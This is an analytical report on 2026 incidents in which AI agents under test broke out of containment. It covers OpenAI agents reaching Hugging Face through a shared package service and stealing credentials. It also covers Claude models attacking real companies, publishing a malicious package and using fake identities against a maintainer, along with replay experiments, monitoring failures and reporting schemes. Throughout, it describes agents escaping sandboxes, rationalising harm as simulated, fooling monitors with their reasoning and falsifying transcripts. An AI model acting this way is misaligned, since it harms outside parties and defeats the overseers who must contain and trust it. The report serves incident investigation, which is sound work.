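The table also shows that investigators are mainly uncertain about how much each technical cause mattered. For the human and organisational causes, they do not know why people acted as they did, but could find out by interviewing perhaps a dozen employees.

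Hugging Face's account gives even less detail. The company says that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in how its systems processed uploads, and that it has closed both, which it calls fixing "the root vulnerability". Its disclosure does not cover who had reviewed that part of the system or whether anyone had raised the danger before. Some Hugging Face users had also left working credentials publicly exposed, and the agents collected 14 of these credentials on 10 July.

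### Comparing the July runs with other runs

A change analysis can start with the tests before and after the rebuild.

| | Before 5 July | From 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Package service | Under the agents' control | Rebuilt, with the known flaws blocked |
| Login | Shared by many runs | Removed from new runs |
| Message board | In use | Erased as a side effect of the rebuild |
| Research model | Trained while agents had a board and internet access | The same |
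| Tasks | Many apparently unsolvable | The same |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | None | None |

All the changes were to the package service. The agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out, and they found another flaw in the same service. A team that had made this comparison on 6 July would have seen how much had stayed the same, provided someone had told it about the agents' behaviour in training.

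A second comparison is with the models that OpenAI's customers use, which have instructions to stay within bounds, filters that block dangerous requests, and another model that reviews risky actions. ExploitGym ran without these protections because OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

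That figure comes from early experiments and does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software, but it still suggests that the setting mattered a great deal. OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the filters, which would have blocked the test itself. The gap in monitoring in July is harder to justify, because someone can read an agent's reasoning without weakening its performance. OpenAI already monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way.

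Comparing the two main models is less useful. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. These shares don't show that the research model was more dangerous. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and without knowing how many ran on each model, nobody can work out which model's agents were more likely to join in.

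### Which barriers held

| Barrier | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents got out through a service they needed for their work | Used but ineffective |
| Isolation from one another | Agents communicated through the same service | Used but ineffective |
| The models' training to stay within bounds | Some agents refused, most did not | Used but largely ineffective |
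| Monitoring of reasoning | OpenAI had monitors but did not run them on these tests | In place but not used |
| Security alerts | They led staff to the agents in June but missed the break-in in July | Partly effective |
| Authority to stop a run | On-call staff advised against stopping on 27 June | In place but not used |
| Safety conditions for a restart | OpenAI has not described any | Unknown |
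| Hugging Face's detection and response | It found the intruders and shut them out | Effective, but late |

OpenAI's isolation and alerts failed partly because the package service was inside both barriers against communication. As at Forsmark, one weakness could defeat two protections meant to work independently.

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had adjusted its monitors to detect the behaviour seen in this incident for its review of old records. If the current system includes those adjustments, the claim is better evidence of how well OpenAI would catch the same attack again than of how an ordinary monitor would have performed in July. An alert would also have helped only if the person responding had reached a different conclusion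 from the one reached on 27 June.

Most of Hugging Face's defences worked individually. The agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack, and Fortune (2026) reports from the company's timeline that most of them failed. But hundreds of agents were trying at once and sharing what they learned, so the attack needed only a few successes. When Hugging Face began to investigate, the commercial AI models it tried first refused to analyse the attackers' commands, because their safeguards against misuse could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

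Luck may also have helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but could not establish what it was. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. If an employee stopped those runs, the report should credit a barrier that worked, but if a routine technical process did, OpenAI should not count on it next time.

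The evidence about the agents is unusually rich, but it has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Agents running on that model had joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained small passages that the agents had falsified as experiments. The investigators found no large-scale falsification, but they note that a more skilful attempt would have been harder to detect.

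### MTO or a systemic method

Hollnagel and Speziali's six questions about coupling and tractability get very different answers depending on when someone asks them.

| Question | On 5 July | In late August |
|---|---|---|
| Had something similar happened before? | Not as far as the leaders of the response knew | Yes, since May, though on a smaller scale |
| Were procedures ready? | Yes, for a security breach | Not for agents that defied their restrictions together |
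| Did people bring it under control quickly? | Apparently | No. Agents were active for 11 days before the alert of 19 July |
| Did it stay within one part of the system? | Apparently, within the package service | No. It reached Hugging Face and accounts on several other services |
| Were the consequences of a familiar kind? | Yes, an outage and a stolen administrator account | Mostly, since stolen credentials and data are familiar |
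| Were they in proportion to the cause? | Roughly | No. Unsolvable test questions led to a break-in at another company |

On 5 July, the answers would have indicated a loosely coupled, tractable system, and so a simple method such as root-cause analysis. OpenAI's responders did roughly that when they found the flaws, fixed them and carried on. By late August, four of the six answers were no, which indicates a tightly coupled system that is hard to describe. Hollnagel and Speziali recommend STAMP or FRAM for such systems. The questions would therefore have been least reliable when the choice of method could have prevented the break-in.

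A systemic method seems to fit the incident as a whole better than MTO. A chart of events and causes cannot usefully show 700 agents acting at once, each influenced by messages from the others. Several of the conditions were also ordinary on their own, since researchers often give models hard tasks, long budgets and a shared source of software. An investigator using FRAM would look at how these conditions combined, while one using MTO might list them as three separate causes and make a recommendation for each.

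STAMP would probably be the more useful of the two, because nearly every failure was a failure of control. Investigators would start from a limit, such as "an agent in a test must never act on systems outside it", and ask who enforced that limit and what information they had. The on-call staff received alerts about the network but apparently not about the agents' reasoning. The leaders of the July response learned about the outage but not why the message board mattered. In each case, people with authority lacked the feedback they needed to use it well. Investigators could ask the same questions about any service that agents share, whereas the July repairs covered only the one the agents had already abused.

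MTO still suits the period from late May to 7 July, when a few people made decisions over several weeks. Investigators could describe that part of the system quite fully if they could interview those people. A sensible team might use MTO for the decisions and STAMP for the controls around the agents. Using both methods takes more work, but OpenAI had already assigned staff from across the company to the incident.

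### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and soon took the package service out of its research environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it announced longer-term measures, which it attributed partly to this incident and partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra.

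| Area | Main measures | State in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stronger isolation for risky code, separate layers of network controls, and regular attacks by OpenAI's own models to find weaknesses | Partly in place |
| Monitoring | Monitors on the reasoning of all models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above that use tools in training or tests | Required, with some work still waiting for upgrades |
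| Training | Rewards for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and practice in distrusting instructions from unauthorised agents | Under way |
| Incident response | Rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run | Mostly still to be written |
| Halting runs | A tool for stopping every test of a given type at once | In development |

Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. Staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop one. This rule is probably the best of the measures, because it doesn't depend on a tired responder recognising a kind of danger that nobody has seen before.

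The rest are less precise, and few have a published deadline. The technical measures were also further along than the organisational ones, as they were in Norway after the Deepwater Horizon accident. Rewarding safe stopping, however, addresses a cause that OpenAI cannot remove directly. OpenAI runs so many training tasks that it struggles to ensure each one has a legitimate solution.

### The pause in September

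On 20 September an agent running on a research model reached the internet again. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a search task in training and was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

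OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Before these could resume, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap, and they had to attack the system themselves to look for others. The pause ended on 1 October.

The three main kinds of corrective action did not work equally well. Detection had become much faster. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' first internet access and the alert that led staff to them, while in September detection took minutes. A likely reason is the new monitoring of the agents' reasoning, which the July runs lacked, though one detection is not enough to estimate how often the monitors miss something.

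Containment failed again, this time in a different place. OpenAI had spent part of August strengthening and attacking its research environment, so either that work missed the gap or a later change created it. OpenAI's technical report had warned that apparently unrelated changes often open such gaps by accident. Forsmark had the same trouble in autumn 2006. Closing each gap is necessary, but it gives little assurance that there isn't another.

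The worst failure was that the run continued after the alert. Under the August rule, staff should have paused it within half an hour of being alerted unless they could show that the alert was false. It is unclear whether the alert, which came on a Sunday, reached anyone, whether that person knew the shutdown had failed, or whether someone decided to wait. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did catch it, but detection was of limited use while the model kept running.

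OpenAI's conduct changed most in how it resumed work. In July it repaired the flaws it knew about and resumed testing within two days of finding a serious compromise. In September, after what seems to have been a much smaller escape, it stopped work on all its most capable models for more than a week while it looked for flaws it did not know about. Public attention after July and the newer models' greater abilities may explain some of that caution. A better test of whether OpenAI has become more cautious would be an alert that staff can easily explain away, like the one on 27 June. Much would then depend on whether people felt free to object. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October fear its communications about their dismissal have discouraged people from doing so, although OpenAI denies that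 it fired them for speaking out.

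## Replay experiments on the models involved in incidents

In a replay experiment, investigators restart an AI agent's model just before the action they want to explain, with one piece of evidence changed, and count how often the harmful action recurs over many runs. They can't run a comparable test on the technician at the invented chemical plant, because they can't send him back to Monday afternoon with a better job sheet to see whether he still leaves the valve closed.

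The most detailed experiments of this kind come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concern four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while Anthropic was testing how well the models could hack.

### Four incidents and two explanations

In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside firm, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. The environments actually had a live internet connection. As is usual in such tests, the filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking were off.

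| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, and broke into an outsider's system | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and took data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
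| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down on a timer, so it attacked neighbouring systems and got into one | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers every incident except the Opus 4.6 one, which Anthropic had not yet found. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, the research model, had stopped by itself.

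By 31 August Anthropic had changed its view, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it blamed both its operational security and the models. Its full assessment, published on 9 September, identified two faults in the models. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them solely on the models' own statements.

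The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the models continued only because the prompt misled them, an accurate prompt and a sealed environment should be enough. If they were looking for reasons to continue, they will probably find others even after these changes.

### The models' own accounts

The investigators first read the chain of thought. At action 81 of nearly 1,900, Mythos 5 wrote that the repository's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would not be acceptable, and then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

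To test how ambiguous the evidence was, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read them that way in only 1 per cent of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent while it was testing whether the internet was real. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since the fresh copies had not read a prompt stating that there was no internet access. But Mythos 5 had hundreds of actions in which to notice that the prompt was wrong, and it never ran a systematic check.

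The investigators also paused the transcripts at many points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88 per cent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when Mythos 5 published the package. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the investigators described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent when they did not.

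Answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Opus 4.7 replied 75 per cent of the time that it had authorisation to enter the real company's system. When the investigators then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had gone too far. The Norwegian guidance warns against questions that contain the interviewer's own theory, and the follow-up may have been one. The model may have worked out the answer by considering the matter, or it may just have gone along with a pointed question.

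A model's statements about what it would do are also a poor guide to its behaviour. In 225 of 300 answers, the research model said it would not proceed if it knew its target was real. It then carried on in 210 of those cases, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or after narrowing its plans.

An unreliable explanation can mislead a monitor as well as an investigator. When Anthropic ran one of its existing AI monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. It flagged about 50 per cent after Anthropic removed the chain of thought. Mythos 5's reasoning had apparently persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. But hiding the reasoning from monitors would not work in general, because the same monitor caught the research model only when that model wrote about the harm it had done.

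### Changing the evidence

The investigators replayed altered versions of the transcripts to the model, then compared how often it took the harmful action or stopped. Such replays do not depend on the model's explanation of its own behaviour.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | It went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, as it did without the signs |
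| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never went ahead by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23 per cent, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A ban from the operator | None |
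| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | It never stopped, compared with 5.5 per cent of replays under the real name |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the system was real | It always stopped |

The first result is the best evidence against the July explanation. With the added signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, yet it attacked as often as before. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, this doubt should have made some difference. Mythos 5 did behave differently when it was certain the target was real, so it seems to have gone ahead unless it had proof. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

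Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that the company was real, so further proof did not change its behaviour, but telling it that it had no permission had a strong effect. Similar attacks can therefore need different remedies. An investigator who had only the sequence of events might have recommended the same remedy for both models.

The replays also undermine the reassurance Anthropic took from the research model in July. When investigators restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If every ten actions carried that same independent chance, the model would have had about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100. If its choices were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is nearer the truth, but in either case the run originally observed was unusual.

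Some of the edits tested possible remedies. When the investigators gave the research model a way to end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. Opus 4.6 had also tried to end its task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. Providing a reliable way to end the task would have taken little effort and might have prevented both incidents.

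A reminder of the scope worked less well. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of its own work came in between. In July Anthropic thought a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet. That may still be right, because the test introduced the limits only after the model had begun to go wrong. But each of these runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work, and the reminder became much less effective after three turns, so an instruction like this is a weak safeguard on its own.

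The method has limits. A replay keeps everything the model did before the chosen moment, so some of the bad behaviour may be the model continuing what it had already started. In longer replays, another Claude model invents the responses from the outside world. AI models also did most of the grading, and people could not check all of it. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions about equally.

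### Rebuilding the task

To study the behaviour from the beginning, Anthropic built a new version of the task, with a realistic but fake internet and no solution within the permitted scope. An automated auditor ran the scenario and played the people in it. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, 82 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so 31 and 33 per cent of the time.

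Anthropic presents this as an improvement, which it is compared with Mythos 5, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored lower than both newer models, at 21 and 22 per cent. The results are better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that the models are steadily improving. A fairly low score also offers little protection, since Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company in four runs.

The auditor tries to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Anthropic also does not know how often a model meets an impossible task with unclear limits in ordinary use. A more serious limitation is that in every harmful run, the model correctly stated that its surroundings were fake in some way, and knowingly attacking a simulation hurts nobody. This is hardly reassuring about Mythos 5, which also said its surroundings were fake when it was on the real internet.

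Another set of tests used ordinary software tasks that the model could not finish without probing the edge of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out of the sandbox in 59 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this, but its chart shows a rate of 70 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. The result matters mainly because it shows that the behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises.

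Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. None of the Claude models available to customers carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. OpenAI had suspected that such rewards contributed to its incident but had no comparison to test the idea. Anthropic's comparison supports it, although it involves a different company's model and a much easier attack.

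### Examining the model's internal activity

Anthropic used two tools to examine the models' internal activity as they worked. One translates this activity into a paragraph of plain English. The other measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word, such as "perhaps".

Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, the first tool produced a description of something real. The second tool found slightly more signs of uncertainty in passages where the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6 per cent) than in comparable passages (8.2 per cent). Both results fit the idea that the model had doubts it did not write down.

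The evidence is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges. The first tool sometimes makes things up. In some answers, Mythos 5 openly argued that it could continue. The tool described these answers as "building a justification for continuing", which sounds like self-deception but may only be a summary of the text.

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is surprising, given that relying on the models' own statements in the July report led Anthropic to conclusions it later withdrew. The comparisons between edited transcripts seem more dependable for judging what caused an action.

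### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes across five models. In one example, a model reasoned that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not detect it. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding such reasoning. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website was simulated. The websites really were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that a model trained largely in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

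The clearest finding concerns Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained the first partly on tasks that it could not legitimately finish, and rewarded it for accepting failure. The second version's training left out these tasks and penalised unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the extra tasks made a model lazy.

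Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out those tasks. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 more tasks of this kind. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, while the released model averaged 4.1.

An MTO team would treat the missing tasks as a technical cause and the choice of version as an organisational one. Experiments can show that the tasks probably mattered, but not who made the choice, whether anyone argued for the other version, or whether a release date made a small decline in the test results easier to accept. The account of Anthropic's wider training has a similar gap. During a month-long freeze in April, the company found problems in over 10 per cent of its training environments. It also reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, but not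 how much time they had to review each warning.

### What the replays leave out

Whatever the models did wrong, none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Investigators cannot explain that misunderstanding by replaying transcripts, because it arose between people at the two companies and the transcripts don't record it.

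The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, in the same partner's environment, and Anthropic did not stop its tests until 23 July. For about six months, apparently nobody at Anthropic or the partner noticed that models that were supposed to be offline could reach the internet. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

Checking the connection before the tests, watching the runs live or reading the logs more thoroughly could have revealed the problem sooner, and Anthropic accepts that it or Irregular could have taken these steps. Anthropic generally used software to review only a sample of the transcripts, after the runs had ended. With the filters off, the sealed environment was almost the only protection. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, but it writes that this effort missed evaluations,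 especially those run by third parties.

To explain these failures, an MTO team would ask what each company thought the other had arranged, whether the contract made either responsible for checking, and who decided that a sample of transcripts was enough. Anthropic invokes blameless review, which is a reason to ask such questions, but its published accounts do not answer them. Irregular is conducting its own investigation. METR has agreed to conduct another and will be able to speak to Anthropic's employees. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate, lighter review based only on the August risk report.

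Anthropic's remedies cover more of the organisation than its experiments do. Outside testers must now confirm that the environment is sealed and the task has a solution, monitor runs as they happen, and phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "you should not access the internet" still makes sense if a model finds a connection. The statement "you do not have internet access" would then be false, which may make the model doubt what it sees.

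### The search for other cases

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six that led to a break-in. That is a rate of about one in 23,500, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5 in the rebuilt task. The figures are compatible because the first covers several models and many tasks they could finish normally, while the second comes from one model in conditions chosen to cause trouble. Unlike the Hammerfest investigators, Anthropic has the total number of runs, which makes it harder to mistake a rare event for a common one.

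The first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but the scan could find only incidents that left recognisable signs, and Claude's review relied on the same family of models whose conduct was in question.

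Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases in which models used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data or on their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

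Anthropic judges that these cases did minimal harm and were much less severe than the four break-ins. Investigators should still know about them, just as they should know about near misses in a nuclear plant. A model that gets around a limit on its browsing tool has treated a barrier as an obstacle to its task, as the models did in the serious incidents.

### The British incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident that July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol took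 both of its actions in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the misconfiguration in Irregular's environments cannot explain what happened here. AISI did make some of the same mistakes as Anthropic. It set no explicit limits on how agents could use the internet, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

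AISI explained its own part more specifically than Anthropic explained the misunderstanding. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. These are organisational causes, and AISI published them a week after the incident, before any replay. It did not say who should have reviewed the old judgement, or when.

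AISI's researchers later rebuilt the test as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, report that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic, studying a different incident, also found that doubt did not deter the model. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

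XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Replays cannot easily settle this, since every replay is itself a test. A model that suspects a test may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's rebuilt task, the newer models did serious harm only when they had concluded that the setting was fake. This fits the second possibility, but in the runs where they behaved well, they may still have done so because they suspected a test.

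## What information investigators and reporting schemes receive

Anthropic can use its transcripts to replay its models' decisions, but not to reconstruct its dealings with Irregular. To investigate human, technical and organisational causes, investigators need the transcripts, prompts, model versions and tool permissions. They also need the alerts that staff received, the decisions of the people on call, the approvals for releases and restarts, the contracts, and interviews with those involved. Outsiders have so far received much more of the technical evidence than of the human and organisational evidence.

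### The records to keep

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell and colleagues list what developers and deployers should put in an incident report, and what they should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including prompts, web pages, reasoning and actions, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
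| The system | The exact version, links to public documentation, and settings such as temperature | Training methods and data, test results, safeguards, and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | What each tool is, what the agent could do with it, and whether it needed a login | What the agent tried to do, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

After a severe incident, investigators may also need to run the same version of the model in the same environment, either at the developer's offices or through a special connection. Users have some of the information, such as which accounts they let the agent use, and the developer can ask them for it.

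With all of this, a team could reconstruct almost everything the agent did at the invented travel company on 6 May. The change log might also show that someone had turned off approval for deletions on 2 April, but not that the developers were tired of approving 200 requests a day. To explain the human and organisational causes, the team would need several records that are not on the list:

- alerts, with who read each one and why they acted or did not
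- approvals to release a model or restart a test, with the evidence the approver saw and any objections
- contracts and messages between the lab and the firms that build its tests
- staff rotas and workloads
- notes of interviews with the people involved

The organisational records that Sidhu and colleagues recommend come closer to showing how people make decisions, but they mostly describe how people are supposed to make them. For example, the written procedure at the hypothetical chemical plant still required an inspection that supervisors had long since stopped making.

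Having staff write one sentence explaining why they closed each alert would be an easy improvement. If OpenAI's on-call staff had done so on 27 June, an investigator would know whether they thought the agents' activity was a normal part of a hacking test. A reason written at the time is also better evidence than one given after the outcome is known.

Companies often delete logs before anyone knows they matter. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed with some approved customers to store nothing. If the travel company kept its logs for 30 days, by 6 May it would have lost every record of how the agent behaved while developers still approved its deletions. Change analysis needs those records to compare the agent's behaviour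 before and after that approval ended.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep records for a default period, extend it when somebody needs to investigate, and set a longer period from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. Approvals and change logs take up little space, so a company could keep them for years even if it can't keep every conversation. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, and investigators may well want to know about decisions made long before an incident.

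### What reporting schemes require

A reporting scheme needs less information than a full investigation, but it affects which incidents people outside the company hear about. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main schemes.

| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | Information about causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No | The provider must investigate and take corrective action |
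| European Commission's template for general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice | No | What went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes left to the final report |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | A short description of the incident |
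| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | The same as in California | A short description of the incident |
| The OECD's 29 criteria | Harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | None | No, the OECD defines them separately as "hazards" | Whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, over-reliance, misuse, human error, and failures in the data, model or system |
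| Public incident databases | News stories and voluntary submissions | None | In some, including the AI Incident Database | Whatever the public sources contain |

In December 2026, a lab's firmest duties to report come from California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The EU's rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies under them since August 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, so the article may have few systems to cover. The OECD's criteria and the public databases are voluntary.

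California's law might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require that harm has already occurred: death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from loss of control over a model. The July incident caused none of these harms. The fourth kind is deception that materially increases catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that includes 700 agents breaking out of a test to cheat on it. The EU's code of practice fits better because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline.

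An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was much narrower. Sidhu and colleagues note that it tied safety incidents to thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. No incident described so far would have come near the casualty threshold, and an investigator who waits for one that does will miss many chances to learn from less harmful incidents.

The schemes also differ on how early they ask about causes. The Commission asks little at first and expects an explanation of the causes in the final report, while the OECD offers a long set of categories from the outset. The Commission's approach seems better for a serious incident, since Anthropic changed its explanation within about six weeks, and a form that required a root cause on day two would mostly have produced guesses. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions can produce uninformative answers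 unless a formal investigation follows. California's law requires only a short, plain statement and does not set up a body to investigate what companies report.

Most of the questions about causes concern the system and how people used it. The OECD's list includes "human error" and "over-reliance", which would cover the developer who asked the travel company's agent to "clear out the old bookings". Neither would prompt the lab to mention that its managers had moved the release forward by three weeks. A regulator could also ask who approved this use of the model and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, without making the form much longer.

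Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Other schemes could copy this rule, because companies want to make repairs at once and a rebuild can destroy evidence, as OpenAI's did in July when it erased the agents' message board.

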